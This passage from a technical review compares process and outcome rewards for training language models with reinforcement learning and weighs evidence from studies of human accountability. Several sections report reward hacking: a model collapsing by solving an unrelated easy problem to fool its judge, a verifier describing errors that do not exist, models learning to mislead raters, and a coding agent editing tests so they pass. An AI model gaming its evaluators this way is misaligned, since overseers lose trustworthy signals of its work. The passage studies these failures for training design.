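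Rewarding process alone may have worked here because the last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually gives the answer, so the process score already includes much of the outcome. Yan and colleagues' milestones mostly leave the answer out. The low accuracy at a weight of 10 percent is harder to explain. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two signals conflicted, but each figure comes from a single training run.

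The most accurate model also had the lowest rate of logically sound reasoning, at 22 percent of its solutions in a sample of 45 problems. The rate was 40 percent for the model trained on the outcome reward alone and 60 percent for the model trained on a blend with 90 percent of the weight on process. The process score assessed each calculation separately, but not whether the steps formed a coherent argument.

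The weight matters more in some other settings. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) describes models that answer questions about sound recordings and earn extra reward when their reasoning meets a list of criteria. Every weight tested worked better than using only the outcome reward, but accuracy peaked at a weight of 0.5 and then fell as training favoured meeting the criteria over answering correctly. When the penalty for length was small, the models wrote overly long responses to satisfy more criteria.

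### When wrong answers earn a bonus

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a learned process score directly to the advantage can reinforce wrong responses. Suppose two responses to a prompt are both wrong, with process scores of 0.8 and 0.2. Their outcome advantages are zero, so adding the process scores gives +0.8 and +0.2, and training makes both responses more likely. If the developer first subtracts the average process score of the wrong responses, the advantages become +0.3 and −0.3. Training then favours the response with the higher process score without favouring wrong answers in general.

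In tests with a 1.5B model, eight responses per prompt and ten evaluation runs, accuracy on MATH-500 was 68.4 percent with the outcome reward alone, 67.8 percent with the process score added, and 74.9 percent with the subtraction. With a 7B model, the method reached 81.5 percent on MATH-500, against 77.3 percent for an outcome-only baseline, but it trailed that baseline by 9 points on a competition test from 2023.

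Subtracting a constant from every response would leave the average training update unchanged and only make it less noisy. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that their subtraction does the same, but they apply it only to wrong responses. This also removes a steady push toward wrong answers, which is a more convincing explanation for the seven-point gain. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from the blended scores, so it cannot give every answer in an all-wrong group a positive advantage.

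Other experiments with added process scores have mixed results. *SARL* (2026) gives equal weight to correct answers and to a score for the structure of the reasoning. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 70.2 to 71.1 percent under PPO, an older training algorithm, but did not rise under GRPO (71.7 and 71.6 percent). *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) reports clearer gains on the task of finding the best explanation for a set of evidence. Its two process scores measure whether the reasoning covers the evidence and whether it connects evidence and explanation in the right direction. Adding either score to the correctness reward improved average accuracy, and adding both improved it more. A 4B model reached 52.1 percent with both scores, compared with 50.3 and 50.2 percent with only one.

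Adding more scores to the reward can hurt performance. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 extra reward functions and tested each one alongside fixed rewards for format and correct answers. The best combination raised F1, their main measure of performance, from 0.609 to 0.795, but adding five of the functions at random lowered it to 0.047. The gain is probably somewhat inflated because they picked the best functions using the same test problems they used to measure it.

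### Rewards in released models

Developers of released models rarely publish controlled comparisons like these. DeepSeek has disclosed more than most, but its reports explain what the company chose and why rather than providing such comparisons. The two reports discussed here date from 2025, so they may not reflect current practice.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives equal weight to its accuracy and format rewards. This is formally a blend of process and outcome rewards, but the format reward only checks that the reasoning appears between designated markers, not whether it is good. It also stops affecting the advantages once every response complies. An early version trained this way, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on the 2024 AIME.

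DeepSeek decided against learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether they scored the process or the outcome, because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training. Retraining the reward models would also have been expensive and complicated. *DeepSeek-R1* also hypothesizes that human ideas of good reasoning might keep a model from finding better methods of its own, which resembles Raith's point about agents who know more than their evaluators.

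DeepSeek had tried process reward models early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists the company's reasons for dropping them. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step or judge whether an intermediate one is correct, and a learned process score "inevitably leads to reward hacking". These objections concern learned scores, so they do not apply in the same way to milestones that a program matches by rule.

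The final DeepSeek-R1 model received one simple process reward. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for R1 equal to the share of words in its reasoning that were in the intended language. The reward slightly lowered performance in a controlled test, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the reasoning easier to read. A developer may therefore use a process reward to improve the reasoning itself, even if the model loses some accuracy.

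A mathematical proof has no final number to check, so DeepSeek later had to score reasoning after all. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier on expert ratings to give a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor gaps and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. The model in training writes a proof and then an assessment of that proof, which includes a score of its own. Its reward is

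$$R=R_{\text{format}}\,(0.76\,R_Y+0.24\,R_Z)$$

where $R_Y$ is the verifier's score for the proof. $R_Z$ is high when the model's own score agrees with the verifier's and the problems it describes are real. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 or 0, so the required format acts as a procedure-first gate. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. A fundamentally flawed proof earns 0.24 if the model assesses it accurately, and nothing if the model claims that it is perfect.

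Shao and colleagues found that the verifier could also earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while describing errors that did not exist. They trained a second model to check the verifier's criticisms and multiplied the verifier's reward by this model's score. The second model's average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. They also retrained the verifier as the proofs improved, the kind of upkeep that DeepSeek had wanted to avoid with R1.

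The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It used a lot of computation to write, check and revise its proofs, so the result does not show how much the reward formula contributed, or whether 0.76 and 0.24 are good weights.

Training length may partly explain why DeepSeek reported less favourable results with learned scores than the academic studies did, because a model needs time to discover how to raise a score without reasoning better. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, while Palandye and colleagues trained for 580 and Ahmadi and colleagues tested each reward function for 500. In R1's second training stage, which lasted 1,700 steps, DeepSeek used learned scores for general helpfulness and safety only in the last 400, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

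## Training that counts step quality only when the answer is correct

An outcome-first gate counts the process score only if the answer is correct, which reverses the order of Punjab's approval rule. Wrong answers therefore can't earn reward for steps that look good, as they can when the two scores are blended. In most experiments with outcome-first gates, a language model judges the reasoning, so the results depend partly on how easily the model in training can fool that judge.

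### Multiplying the two scores

The simplest version is the product that Chen and colleagues use to train models to search images:

$$R=c\,p$$

where $c$ is the outcome reward, 1 or 0, and $p$ is the process score. The table shows average accuracy on six tests for one of their four models, Qwen3-VL-4B.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (answers without zooming) | 40.1% |
| Recorded searches only | 31.4% |
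| Recorded searches, then outcome reward | 34.0% |
| Recorded searches, then product, judge has no human record | 36.4% |
| Recorded searches, then product, judge has the matching human record | 44.3% |
| Recorded searches, then product, judge has another question's record | 28.6% |

The product beat the outcome reward by 10.3 points here, and by 2.5 to 6.3 points for the other three models. Part of the gain only made up for the 8.7 points of accuracy lost in learning to zoom. The model trained with the product scored 4.2 points higher than the untrained model.

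Most of the product's advantage came from giving the judge a record of how a person had searched the same image. Without that record, the product gained only 2.4 points over the outcome reward, and with the wrong record it lost more than 5. Requiring a correct answer stops a bad process score from promoting wrong answers, but the score still ranks the correct ones, and ranking them badly can be worse than not ranking them at all.

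Chen and colleagues also report that outcome-only training made the model search worse on the hardest test. Accuracy rose from 6.6 to 8.5 percent, while the average process score of the correct answers fell from 71.5 to 65.6 out of 100. But those accuracies correspond to 7 and 9 correct answers out of 106, so the two average scores come from very few searches.

Another experiment suggests that the process score matters most early in training. Chen and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 400 questions with the product and another with the outcome reward, then trained both on 600 more questions with the outcome reward alone. The second stage added 6.1 points for the first copy and 0.9 for the second. Teaching good searches first may give the outcome reward better behaviour to reinforce, although the first copy also benefited from the human records.

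Multiplication has a drawback when the judge fails to recognize a valid method. If a correct answer gets a process score of 0, its reward is 0, the same as for a wrong answer. A developer can avoid this by guaranteeing every correct answer some credit. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, use

$$R=c\,\big[0.6+0.4\min(1,\,p/4)\big]$$

with a process score $p$ from 1 to 5, so a correct answer earns between 0.7 and 1. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, give a correct answer 0.25 and add up to about 0.86 for its steps. A separate 0.10 for the right format is available to wrong answers too.

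Guaranteeing some credit for any correct answer raises the reward for lucky guesses as well as for unusual methods. In the earlier group of four responses, multiplying correctness by step quality gave the sound correct answer an advantage of +1.63 and the lucky one 0. If 60 percent of the reward depends only on correctness, these advantages become +1.26 and +0.70, so training also makes the lucky answer more likely.

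StructReward uses a program instead of a judge to compare the result of each step with the steps of a reference solution. The process score is the share of the response's steps that match. Padding therefore lowers the score, but leaving steps out can raise it. Under this formula, a one-step response that gives the correct final result can earn a full process score if that result appears in the reference.

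### A judge that stopped noticing wrong answers

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, compared an outcome reward, a process reward, the product of the two and a new rule on the same model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses per problem, and measured accuracy throughout training on OlympiadBench, a test of 674 competition problems.

The judge was another language model, which read the problem, a reference solution and the response. It gave 1 for completely correct reasoning, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal errors or for a solution that didn't address the problem.

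With the process reward alone, accuracy rose to 44.0 percent in the first 300 training steps. Then responses grew longer while accuracy stagnated. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6 to 2.4 percent within 100 steps. The average reward reached its maximum of 1, and responses grew to about 6,500 tokens.

Tan and colleagues looked at the collapsed model's responses. In three attempts at a hard number theory problem, the model began sensibly and then switched to an unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors. All three gave the answer 2, which was correct for the exercise but not for the original problem. The model had apparently learned that a neat solution to an easy problem would get a high score from the judge, even though the judge's instructions were to score such responses 0.

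The same judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 91 percent of 500 responses. But none of those responses came from a model trained for hundreds of steps to get high scores from the judge. High agreement on ordinary responses is therefore weak evidence that a process score is safe to use as a reward.

The collapse probably reinforced itself. Once a long, wrong response received a better score than others in its group, GRPO gave it a positive advantage and made similar responses more likely. An outcome-first gate prevents this by giving wrong responses no credit for step quality. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, training with the product reward did not collapse, and responses stayed below about 1,700 tokens.

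### Groups with nothing to compare

Training with the outcome reward was stable, but accuracy peaked at 46.3 percent at step 750 and had fallen to 43.0 percent by step 1,090. Meanwhile, the share of responses with an advantage of zero rose from about 40 percent to 69 percent.

GRPO provides no learning signal when all of the model's attempts at a problem succeed or all of them fail. As training continues, the model succeeds on every attempt for more of the problems.

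Entirely correct groups and entirely wrong groups were probably both common. The model's average accuracy on the training problems levelled off at about 55 to 62 percent. If half the answers in the mixed groups were correct, about 43 percent of all groups were entirely correct and about 26 percent were entirely wrong. An outcome-first gate can restore a signal only in the entirely correct groups.

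Loss of signal explains the plateau in accuracy better than the decline. Groups with zero advantages leave the model unchanged, so something else must have made it worse. By step 750, the model had been through the training problems almost five times. Most of the remaining updates may have come from a shrinking set of problems near the limit of its ability, and repeated training on those may have worsened its performance on others.

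### Comparing correct answers with one another

PAPO, short for Process-Aware Policy Optimization, calculates two advantages and adds them. The outcome advantage compares all the responses in the group in the usual way. The process advantage compares only the correct ones:

$$A_i=\frac{c_i-\bar c}{s_c}+\frac{p_i-\bar p_C}{s_{p,C}}$$

Here $\bar c$ and $s_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the outcome rewards in the whole group, and $\bar p_C$ and $s_{p,C}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the process scores among correct answers. The second term is zero for wrong answers, and for every answer if fewer than two are correct.

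Suppose a group has two correct and two wrong answers, and the correct ones have process scores of 1 and 0.5. The outcome advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, as in the earlier example. The two process scores have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so normalizing them adds 1 to the advantage of the correct answer with sound steps and subtracts 1 from that of the one with flawed steps. The totals are 2, 0, −1 and −1.

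Under the product, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of about 0.415. The table compares the results and adds a second group in which all four answers are correct.

| Response | Outcome alone | Product | PAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Two correct, two wrong* | | | |
| Correct, process 1 | +1.00 | +1.51 | +2.00 |
| Correct, process 0.5 | +1.00 | +0.30 | 0.00 |
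| Each wrong answer | −1.00 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| *All four correct* | | | |
| Each of three with process 1 | 0.00 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| One with process 0.5 | 0.00 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

In the mixed group, the product rule still makes the flawed answer more likely, while PAPO leaves its likelihood unchanged. When all four answers are correct, the two rules give identical advantages, because PAPO's outcome term is zero and multiplying the process score by 1 doesn't change it.

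Tan and colleagues instead argue that the product leaves advantages near zero when every answer is correct and the process scores are similar. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so small differences produce advantages as large as big differences do. Under the published formulas, the advantages are zero only if the process scores are exactly equal, and then PAPO's are zero too. PAPO's lead over the product must therefore come from groups with both correct and incorrect answers, or from details of the training program that the formulas leave out.

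The lead was large. Tan and colleagues also tried calculating the process advantage over the whole group, counting wrong answers as 0. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Rule | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome alone | 46.3% | 80.2% |
| Product | 46.7% | 80.2% |
| Separate advantages, process compared over all responses | 49.6% | 81.2% |
| PAPO | 51.3% | 82.3% |

In the mixed group above, the version in the third row gives +2.51, +1.30, −1.90 and −1.90. The gap between the sound and flawed answers is the same as under the product, so better ranking of correct answers can't explain this version's 2.9-point lead. But the version roughly doubles the updates from mixed groups and leaves those from entirely correct groups unchanged. Part of PAPO's gain may likewise come from giving mixed groups more weight.

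The 46.3 and 51.3 percent figures are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations below 1 point. In a separate set of matched runs, the peaks were 45.0 and 50.0 percent. The gain is therefore fairly stable at about 5 points, although picking each method's best point by its test score slightly inflates all the accuracies.

PAPO also improved average accuracy for the other four models that Tan and colleagues tried. On the mathematics tests, it added 2.1 points for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 3.6 for the 7-billion model and 4.9 for a 14-billion model. A larger judge with a five-level scale raised the 7-billion model's OlympiadBench accuracy from 51.3 to 54.7 percent, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that the judge's quality matters a great deal.

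Two controls help to rule out simpler explanations. When Tan and colleagues replaced the process scores with random numbers, accuracy peaked at 42 to 43 percent, lower than with the outcome reward, so filling empty groups with just any signal is not enough. Length was another possible explanation, because PAPO's responses grew to about 4,600 tokens. When the researchers rewarded longer correct answers instead, accuracy reached 47.0 percent and later fell to 40.5 percent. Some of PAPO's extra length was useful checking. On problems that both models solved, 48 percent of PAPO's responses included an explicit verification step, compared with 23 percent after outcome-only training.

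PAPO can give a correct answer a lower advantage than a wrong one. This cannot happen with eight responses per problem, though the margin is sometimes small. But suppose ten of 16 responses are correct, and one of the ten has a process score of 0.5 while the others have 1. The flawed correct answer gets an advantage of −2.23, and each wrong answer gets −1.29, so training would push hardest against a correct answer with only minor flaws. A developer who increases the group size may therefore need to reduce the weight of the process advantage. However, halving that weight lowered OlympiadBench accuracy by about 3 points in the experiments with eight responses.

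Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports less favourable results from separate normalization. He trained a model to answer questions by searching a text collection, with five rewards for accuracy, use of evidence, economy and other behaviour. All four versions that normalized each reward separately did worse than one that combined the rewards before normalizing. He argues that the five rewards rose and fell together, so normalizing them separately produced conflicting updates.

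The two results are compatible because Verma normalized each reward over the whole group, while PAPO compares process scores only among correct answers, which all have the same outcome. His evidence is also limited, since one of the four versions crashed and another ran out of memory.

### How strict the gate should be

A developer can also soften the gate by giving a wrong answer a reduced process score instead of nothing. Tu and colleagues compared three degrees of strictness on three-part proof problems, in which each part built on the one before. During training, the model saw human-written solutions to the first two parts and had to solve the third. A language model judged whether the proof was correct and how good the reasoning was.

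| Gate | Accuracy | Correct out of 46 | Wrong answers with high process scores that could earn credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a blend) | 39.13% | 18 | 34.2% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 19 | 18.7% |
| Hard | 45.65% | 21 | 0% |

The results fall in the order that supporters of gates would expect, but with only 46 test problems, the hard gate's lead over no gate is just three problems. The zero in the last column follows from the rule, since a hard gate gives no reward for a wrong answer.

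Judging by other figures in the study, the three-problem gap between the gates could easily be chance. The hard gate's result is an average of three training runs, which solved 20, 21 and 22 problems. Tu and colleagues give no such range for the other two gates. When they trained the same model without hints, its three runs solved 11, 15 and 16 problems, a spread wider than that gap.

This comparison uses the best of the nine hard-gate settings tried. The nine averaged 42.1 percent, and the worst scored 39.4 percent, about the same as no gate. The soft gate trailed a typical hard-gate setting by less than one problem.

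The experiment is a narrower test than it appears, because the model wrote only two responses to each problem. With two responses, GRPO gives the better one a fixed positive advantage and the other an equal negative one, whatever the difference in reward. If the ungated version used the same weights, a correct answer received at least 0.7 and a wrong one at most 0.3, since the judge could not give a wrong answer more than 3 out of 5 for process. The correct answer would therefore get the positive advantage with or without the gate. The gate would change training only when both answers were wrong, by preventing the model from learning to imitate the one with the higher process score.

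Verma gives a clearer example of the harm of training without a correctness gate. His search model first trained on a weighted sum of the five rewards, and it learned to search and cite like a careful researcher. Its training score held at about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent.

His remedy was a gate that opens gradually. The outcome score $f$ measures how much the answer overlaps with the reference answer, from 0 to 1, and the reward is

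$$R=f+\frac{f}{1+e^{-f}}\,b$$

where $b$ combines the rewards and penalties for search behaviour. If $b$ is 0.5, an answer with no overlap earns 0, and a perfect one earns 1.37. The weighted sum would have paid 0.5 for the first.

A smooth gate makes sense when answers can be partly right, because the reward then rises steadily as an answer improves. But when an answer is entirely wrong, the gate removes penalties for bad steps as well as bonuses for good ones. A model that makes 20 repetitive searches and gets nothing right earns 0, the same as one that makes a single sensible search and fails. If wasted searches are expensive, the developer may prefer to penalize them whatever the outcome.

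### Training only on responses where the scores agree

The process score can be used to select training responses instead of being included in the reward. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) keeps correct answers with high process scores and wrong answers with low ones, and discards the rest. Among the responses it keeps, correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a problem. Four are correct, with process scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and four are wrong, with scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Training keeps the two correct responses with the highest scores (0.9 and 0.8) and the two wrong ones with the lowest (0.3 and 0.1). Each correct response kept has an advantage of +1, and each wrong one has −1.

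This filter doesn't penalize a good attempt for a late mistake, as a gate does. Under the product, the wrong answer with a process score of 0.8 gets the same negative advantage as the one with 0.1, so training discourages its sound early steps along with the mistake. The filter drops that answer instead. It also drops the lucky guess with a process score of 0.3, which the product would give a smaller reward.

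Filtering wastes the compute used to generate and score the responses it discards. If every answer to a problem is correct, every remaining reward is still 1, so filtering doesn't fix the loss of signal that PAPO addresses. It also only partly protects against a judge that is easily gamed. A wrong answer can never earn a positive reward, but a padded correct answer can still be selected for training over a concise one.

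### When correct answers are rare

The main objection to counting step quality only when the answer is correct is that the model learns nothing until it gets an answer right. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 2 percent chance of success. In a group of eight attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is $1-0.98^8$, or about 15 percent. The other 85 percent of groups produce no update, even if some of the failures were nearly correct and others were nonsense.

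Under both rules, the quality of the reasoning makes a difference only when a group has at least two correct answers, which happens in about 1 percent of groups at this success rate. With only one correct answer, PAPO's process term is zero. Under the product, that answer has the only positive reward, and dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of 2.65 whatever its process score.

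Tan and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by removing every training problem that a reference model had failed in all eight attempts. Their results therefore show how PAPO works on problems the reference model solved at least once, but provide little evidence about using it to teach a model something it can't yet do.

Verma ran into the problem with a 32-billion-parameter model training on competition math with an outcome reward. On about 70 percent of training steps, every answer was wrong and the model learned nothing. He had drafted an order to stop the run when he noticed that the remaining steps had an average reward of 0.48. The model was still learning from the problems it could sometimes solve, but most of the computation was wasted.

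He suggests three remedies for a gate that stays shut:

- Train the model on worked solutions first, until it succeeds often enough for the gate to open.
- Give partial credit for the outcome, such as the fraction of a list that the answer gets right.
- Start with problems the model can sometimes solve and add harder ones later.

Training on worked solutions first can lower accuracy before raising it, as happened when Chen and colleagues used recorded searches. Partial credit provides a training signal on hard problems, but it again lets the model earn reward without solving them. Verma advises rewarding intermediate steps only when a program can check each one independently, as with the milestones that earn credit for wrong answers in Yan and colleagues' experiments. Starting with easier problems keeps the rule that step quality counts only when the answer is correct, but the developer has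 to keep adjusting the mix of problems as the model improves.

Another option, used in DAPO, is to discard groups in which every answer has the same outcome and generate more until there are enough mixed groups. At a 2 percent success rate, finding one mixed group of eight would take about 54 responses on average, so this method requires much more computation on the hard problems where a gated reward most often gives no training signal.

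Hints can make correct answers more common without changing the reward. Tu and colleagues trained the same model with and without hints, which were solutions to the earlier parts of each problem, then tested every version without them. Average accuracy rose from 30.4 percent to 45.7 percent with human-written hints and to 39.1 percent with hints from another language model. These gains are larger than the differences between the three gates.

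The hints had to be relevant to help. When Tu and colleagues tried the same gated reward on other models with hints from unrelated problems, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary GRPO without hints. This suggests that the gated process score contributed little by itself, although the irrelevant hints may have been distracting. A model that rarely succeeds may benefit more from help in reaching correct answers than from finer scoring of the few it finds.

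## Which design features carry over from people to models

Applying findings about employees and forecasters to language models is an argument by analogy. No experiment seems to have compared people and models under the same evaluation schemes. The closest thing to a direct test compares them as checkers of written solutions. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write solutions that a much smaller model could check, and people then found those solutions easier to check too. For other design choices, the best available evidence is whether separate studies of people and models find similar effects for the same reason.

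### How much weight to put on process

Weighting process and outcome equally worked tolerably well for both people and models. Forecasters judged half on process were individually about as accurate as those judged on accuracy alone, and the even blend that Yan and colleagues tried usually made models slightly more accurate. These results don't show which weight is best, because the forecasting tournament used only one, and there was no clear optimum in the training runs that used nine.

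In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) combined an outcome reward with a process score. The process score was 1 if a second model gave the same answer from the reasoning alone as it did from the reasoning and the question together. Among the weights they tried, weighting the two equally worked best. It made the reasoning clearer without lowering accuracy.

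A measure with an official weight of 50 percent can have a lot of influence or very little, depending on how much its scores vary. A process score that barely varies within a group has little effect on GRPO's advantages when some answers are right and others wrong. Similarly, if principals give nearly every teacher the same observation rating, test scores will determine the ranking whatever the official weights are. This lesson carries over safely to models because it is arithmetic and doesn't depend on how anyone responds to a score.

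Choosing a better weight also can't make an uninformative score useful. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes adding process rewards for logic and algebra problems, using several kinds of score and weighted combinations with the outcome. None helped at any of the three model sizes or on either dataset.

### Where the process score comes from

Half of the tournament's process score rewarded behaviours that had accompanied accuracy in earlier years. Many learned step scores are similarly based on what has accompanied success. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes methods that predict from a partial solution how likely the model is to succeed, and use that prediction to reward progress. Both kinds of score can reward habits that accompany success without contributing to it. For example, if correct solutions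 often include a sentence announcing a check, a learned score may reward that sentence even when no check follows.

Learning from final answers also makes it hard to locate mistakes. Suppose a ten-step solution fails because of an error in step seven. A scorer that spreads the blame evenly will mark down the six correct steps before it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) proposes scoring a solution by its weakest step, which concentrates the blame on that step. A scorer trained this way outperformed others trained on final answers, but it still has to infer which step was weakest from whether the final answer was right.

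A developer can instead base the process score on human critiques. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained models to evaluate other models' responses, and scored each critique they wrote by its similarity to a human one. For both models tested, adding this score to the outcome reward worked better than using the outcome reward alone, and the advantage was steady after about 70 training steps.

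People's judgments also have weaknesses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) distinguishes being correct from being rated highly, and argues that ordinary training on ratings can teach a model to mislead its raters even if nobody intends it. The tournament may have had a milder form of this problem, since its raters tended to prefer longer comments.

The warning about fitted scores therefore applies to both people and models. It is probably more serious for models, because the forecasters did not know exactly which behaviours were scored, whereas training can find them by trial and error. In both settings, evaluators should keep checking whether high process scores still go with good results once the scores have consequences. For instance, the judge that Tan and colleagues used agreed well with people on ordinary responses but later rewarded wrong ones.

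### Whether procedure or results come first

Banks, Punjab's government and many manufacturers count results only if the procedure was acceptable, which stops people from benefiting from unacceptable means, such as exceeding a trading limit. Training experiments with gates usually reverse the order and count step quality only if the answer is correct. This stops a model from earning reward for reasoning that looks good but leads to a wrong answer.

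The difference makes sense if the more dependable check comes first in each setting. For a mathematics problem, that is the check on the answer, since a program can do it immediately and a bad line of algebra harms nobody. Checking the process is more dependable for a trade or a new product, because the results may take months to appear, depend on luck and fail to reflect some of the harm.

Kirchner and colleagues compared two training rewards, one that put correctness first and one that put convincingness first. In its helpful role, the model had to write correct solutions that convinced a small verifier model, and in its sneaky role, it had to write wrong solutions that did. The correctness-first reward gave a wrong answer in the helpful role a fixed penalty of −2 and a correct one the verifier's score. The convincingness-first reward gave −1 to any solution with a below-average score,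 whether or not it was correct. Above the average, a correct solution earned its margin over the average, and a wrong one was penalized by the same amount.

The table gives an example for the helpful role, with verifier scores that average zero.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward, correctness first | Reward, convincingness first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, convincing | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Wrong, convincing | 0.6 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
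| Correct, unconvincing | −0.6 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | −1.2 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

Putting convincingness first worked better, because when correctness came first, successive verifiers did not become consistently harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find errors. They may also not have chosen the best settings for that version, they say. The result shows that the usual order isn't always best, particularly when the developer wants readable solutions as well as correct ones. But it comes from an unusual contest between models, so it doesn't establish that process should come first in ordinary mathematics training.

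A procedure-first gate would also suit training when some actions are forbidden regardless of the outcome. Suppose a coding model must fix a bug without editing the tests. In a group of four attempts, three fail without editing the tests, and one edits the tests so that they pass.

| Rule | Reward for the edited tests | Advantage of the edited tests | Advantage of each honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
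| Outcome alone | 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Procedure-first gate, violation earns 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Violation earns −1 | −1 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

If a gate reduces the reward to zero, training stops encouraging the violation but, in this group, doesn't discourage it. To discourage it, the developer has to make a violation score lower than an honest failure. An outcome-first gate would be a poor substitute because it ignores violations in failed attempts, as Verma's gate does.

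A developer can evaluate process both before and after outcome by checking for forbidden actions first, then correctness, then step quality. Cooper's product reviews have a similar structure. The human evidence suggests limiting the first check to violations that a program can detect reliably and that good work never requires. Otherwise the check may block good work, as slow approval did in Punjab.

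### Early guidance followed by outcome evaluation

Process accountability gave forecasters no detectable advantage early in the tournament. The organizers did not switch anyone from process to outcome evaluation partway through, so the case for that sequence comes from model training. It was usually the most accurate of the combinations Yan and colleagues tried, despite one large loss of accuracy on easy problems.

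The human evidence is more relevant to teaching a process first and then judging only results. The tournament's most accurate experimental group worked this way. Yu and colleagues tried something similar on eight tasks, including small sudokus and matrix manipulation. On these tasks, training with only the outcome reward had left the model with reasoning that barely affected its answers and didn't help a reader work them out.

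The researchers first trained the model on explanations that they had asked a stronger model to write as if teaching a student. They then trained it with the outcome reward alone. Accuracy levelled off at about 30 percent without the explanations and reached roughly 50 to 63 percent with larger sets of them. The reasoning also became much clearer. After training on 512 explanations, the second model gave the same answer with and without the question about 75 percent of the time, compared with less than 10 percent without any.

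Teaching made much less difference in the tournament, where outcome-accountable forecasters were about as accurate without it as with it. Most of the forecasters were highly educated and probably had workable methods already, while Yu and colleagues' model had little useful reasoning to build on. Across their full set of 40 tasks, the clearer the reasoning was before outcome training, the clearer it tended to be afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.62). Outcome training may therefore strengthen whatever habits a model starts with, so early guidance would help most when those habits are poor.

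This could also be true of people. In one of the phone experiments, process accountability helped students with low scores on abstract reasoning but not those with high scores. Testing the idea properly would require moving some novices from process to outcome evaluation and judging others on outcomes throughout.

### Difficulty

Findings about difficulty seem to differ between people and models. Process accountability improved people's predictions when the effects of features added up, but had no detectable benefit when the features interacted. Yan and colleagues' blend helped models most on hard problems.

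The pattern for models is weaker than it looks. The percentages in Yan and colleagues' analysis are based on 43 easy problems, 323 medium ones and 134 hard ones. The blend solved only six more hard problems than the outcome reward alone. Taking the larger of the two scores solved one more easy problem, four more medium ones and one more hard one, so its benefit did not grow with difficulty.

Tan and colleagues' results depend on how one measures improvement. The table compares their method, PAPO, with outcome-only training on two mathematics tests, the harder of which is OlympiadBench.

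| Model | OlympiadBench: gain in points | OlympiadBench: share of errors removed | MATH-500: gain in points | MATH-500: share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.3 | 5% | 4.2 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 9% | 2.1 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.5 | 12% | 5.1 | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.1 | 14% | 2.6 | 14% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 5.2 | 16% | 1.9 | 23% |

Four of the five models gained more percentage points on the harder test, but an easy test leaves less room for such gains. As a share of the errors that remained after outcome-only training, every model's improvement was at least as large on the easier test. The evidence does not establish that process scores help models more on hard problems, but it does show that they can help on hard problems, which the experiments on people did not show.

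One explanation is that the scores carry different information. A student who justified her predictions about phones received no new information about which phones were popular. A milestone such as "33 of the numbers are divisible by 3" is a fact about the problem, and a program can check whether a response contains it. Yan and colleagues describe their milestones as a specialized form of outcome reward. On that view, their experiment compares frequent with infrequent outcome evaluation, and provides less evidence about judging how someone works.

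Other experiments fit this explanation if the important factor is information about the task. Yu and colleagues' rewards for clear reasoning contained no such information and did not reliably raise accuracy on tasks where the untrained model almost always failed. The judge of image searches helped much more when it had a record of how a person had searched the same image. But verification alone isn't sufficient, since one of the failed designs in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* used a program to match the values of intermediate variables.

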